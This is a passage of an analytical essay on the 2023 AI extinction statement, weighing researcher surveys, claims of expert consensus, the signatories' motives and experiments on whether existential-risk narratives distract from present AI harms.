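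Whether a government should wait for the panel's report also depends on how fast the danger builds up. If the report takes a year and the danger builds up evenly over ten, a government that waits loses a tenth of the benefit and saves 14.4 million, which is still more than it would save by choosing a measure now without the report. If the danger builds up over two years, waiting saves only 8 million, and the government should act at once. Starting with one measure and switching later would be better than either, if switching were easy. Von der Leyen and Sunak disagreed about whether to hurry. They needed, among other things, an estimate like this, but neither gave one.

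A scenario would supply the missing details of how extinction could happen, which step a government could interrupt, and by when. Price's main example shows the difference. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned NASA that cold weather would damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The forecast for launch day was freezing, so they recommended delaying the launch. The case does show, as Price intends, what happens when managers override their experts. But NASA's managers knew what the engineers wanted them to do, whereas a minister who takes the extinction statement seriously still has to work out which measure to take.

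Without a scenario, nobody can even tell whether von der Leyen's and Sunak's supercomputers would make the 1% larger or smaller. More public computing power could help academics study how AI systems fail, or it could add new competitors to an AI race.

### Was there a consensus?

Dowden called the warning an "expert consensus". A list of signatures can't establish one, because the Center for AI Safety published the names of people who agreed and had no count of those who didn't. Self-selection can greatly skew measured opinion on this subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the question gave a median estimate of 40–60% for the chance of extinction or something comparable before the event began. AI researchers asked a similar question gave a median of 5%.

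The 5% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the best-known survey in the field, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They surveyed 2,778 researchers between 5 and 24 October 2023, after Dowden's speech and just before Sunak's. In one question, they asked how probable it was that future progress in AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. That is existential risk in the broad sense, so the answers are at best an upper limit on the probability respondents gave to extinction alone. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers.

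Grace and colleagues put two variants of the question to other randomly chosen respondents. One set a time limit of a hundred years, and the other asked only about disasters caused by human inability to control AI. The share who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 41% to 51% and was highest for the question about control. This is inconsistent, because disasters from loss of control are only some of the disasters AI could cause. The difference is small and different people answered each question, but it suggests that the exact percentages are unreliable.

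The same survey contains better evidence for what the signatories wrote. Seventy per cent of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. They were much more divided on other questions. Asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. A smaller majority, 55%, thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

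Other groups have given lower estimates or disagreed. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise in which 88 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. They also cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists, in which 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% did not. That result counts against Dowden's word "consensus", since the sentence he was quoting sets AI beside nuclear war. The superforecasters' figure is less of a problem for the sentence itself, because a 0.38% chance of losing 8 billion people is still about 30 million expected deaths.

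Some researchers rejected the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If enough sceptics did the same, the results would be too gloomy. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that the median answer was the same, 5%, among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people were overrepresented, but a weaker one to Dietterich's objection that such questions promote the idea they ask about, because people who have never thought about a subject may be the easiest to influence.

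A newer and larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), may suggest less concern about existential risk. Only 3% of the 4,260 researchers surveyed named it when asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). The survey deliberately did not ask for probabilities, because O'Donovan and colleagues think they hide how uncertain and varied scientists' opinions are.

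The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about fake news. The 3% may also omit some related worries, since O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, and could have put an answer about terrorists under malicious use. The 3% still refutes any suggestion that AI researchers fear extinction most, which an audience might well have taken from von der Leyen's speech.

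Neither sample is ideal. Grace's team paid respondents and heard from 15% of the people they contacted. O'Donovan's team wrote to 99,516 people and used about 4% as many responses. Those responses date from June and July 2024, before most of the advances and incidents that alarmed governments in 2026. Researchers' opinions can change quickly. In the fourteen months between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved thirteen years earlier.

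A much smaller survey helps to explain how researchers can support prioritising AI risk while doubting how serious it is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Field found two clusters of opinion, one viewing AI as a tool that people can control and the other viewing it as an agent that people may be unable to control.

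In 2023 there was fairly broad agreement that AI safety deserved more attention, but no consensus about how likely extinction was. Sunak's admission that experts disagreed described the field better than Dowden's phrase. The stronger claim persists in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which asserts "a broad consensus" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat. It cites the extinction statement and the finding that 38% of researchers, a large minority, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

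### Authority

Quoting experts is an appeal to authority, which is not always a fallacy. Most people are right to believe that smoking causes cancer, even though they have never read a study on it. Price recommends listening to experts about new risks "insofar as you can tell who they are", and adds that experts who dismiss an extinction risk must be much surer than those who raise it, because wrongly dismissing such a risk would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it.

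This justifies Dowden's reply to people who called the danger science fiction, but it doesn't support everything he used it to argue. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and the same is true of most of the computer scientists on the Center's list. Choosing between a law and a voluntary agreement requires another kind of expertise, in how companies respond to rules. Hinton's opinion on neural networks deserves great weight, but he gave no opinion on licensing in this statement, and it would have deserved rather less weight if he had.

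### Self-interest

Besides alleging regulatory capture, critics said the warning made AI companies' products sound powerful. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about the dangers of AI from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies".

A motive to sign can make a warning weak evidence, though it does not make the warning false. Suppose a chief executive would sign with 80% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it were not, since signing is good publicity either way. Someone who starts by giving a 1% chance that the danger is real should then raise that only to about 1.3% after seeing the executive's signature. If a professor with nothing to sell would sign with 60% probability if the danger were real and 20% if it were not, the professor's signature should raise the same person's estimate from 1% to about 3%. More than 100 professors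 of AI signed, so the objection does not apply to much of the list.

It is a stronger objection to how leaders used the list. Guterres and Sunak both treated the developers' own alarm as an especially strong reason to act, but on this view that alarm should be discounted most. They could reply that most industries deny their products' dangers, and that a company that admits them takes a real risk with its regulators and customers. If so, the 60% in the example is far too high, though nobody outside the companies knows the right figure.

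Price regards attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm as noise that a good institution should filter out "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice". Measures, at least, can be checked more directly by asking who benefits from each one. Licences could protect established companies from new competitors. A panel that includes technology companies gives them a say in how others see their risks, and voluntary rules place little burden on them, but cheap computing for European start-ups helps their rivals. The statement contains none of these measures, so the signatories' motives have to be judged by what they lobbied for afterwards.

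### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023, critics including people at Human Rights Watch argued that scientists should concentrate on AI's known risks and that speculation about future ones was a distraction. A House of Lords committee later took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to divert policymakers from cyber attacks or child abuse material, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Another criticism in the article is that the people who call extinction the most important risk mostly live in rich countries, while people in poorer ones are already suffering from misinformation.

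Dan Hendrycks said on the day the statement was released that societies can manage several risks at once, and that "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" People can worry about more than one risk, but money and ministers' time spent on one may leave less for the others.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less worried about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. The second experiment included 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely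 and how serious those outcomes were.

The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, when it should have dropped if the critics were right. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

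One result favoured the critics, but it was probably due to chance. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants and found no significant change.

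These are careful experiments, but they tested members of the public who had just read a few headlines. Officials have to divide their budgets and time among competing issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

The only evidence on whether the statement distracted officials from present harms comes from individual cases, and they conflict. Guterres used the warning to introduce a briefing on online hate, and von der Leyen used it to push for faster passage of a law that dealt mostly with present harms. The critics' best example is the British institute's shift away from bias in 2025, though other officials kept responsibility for the subject. Showing distraction would require comparing how much staff time, money and parliamentary debate each government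 gave to present harms before and after May 2023, and then separating the effect of the statement from the effect of ChatGPT.
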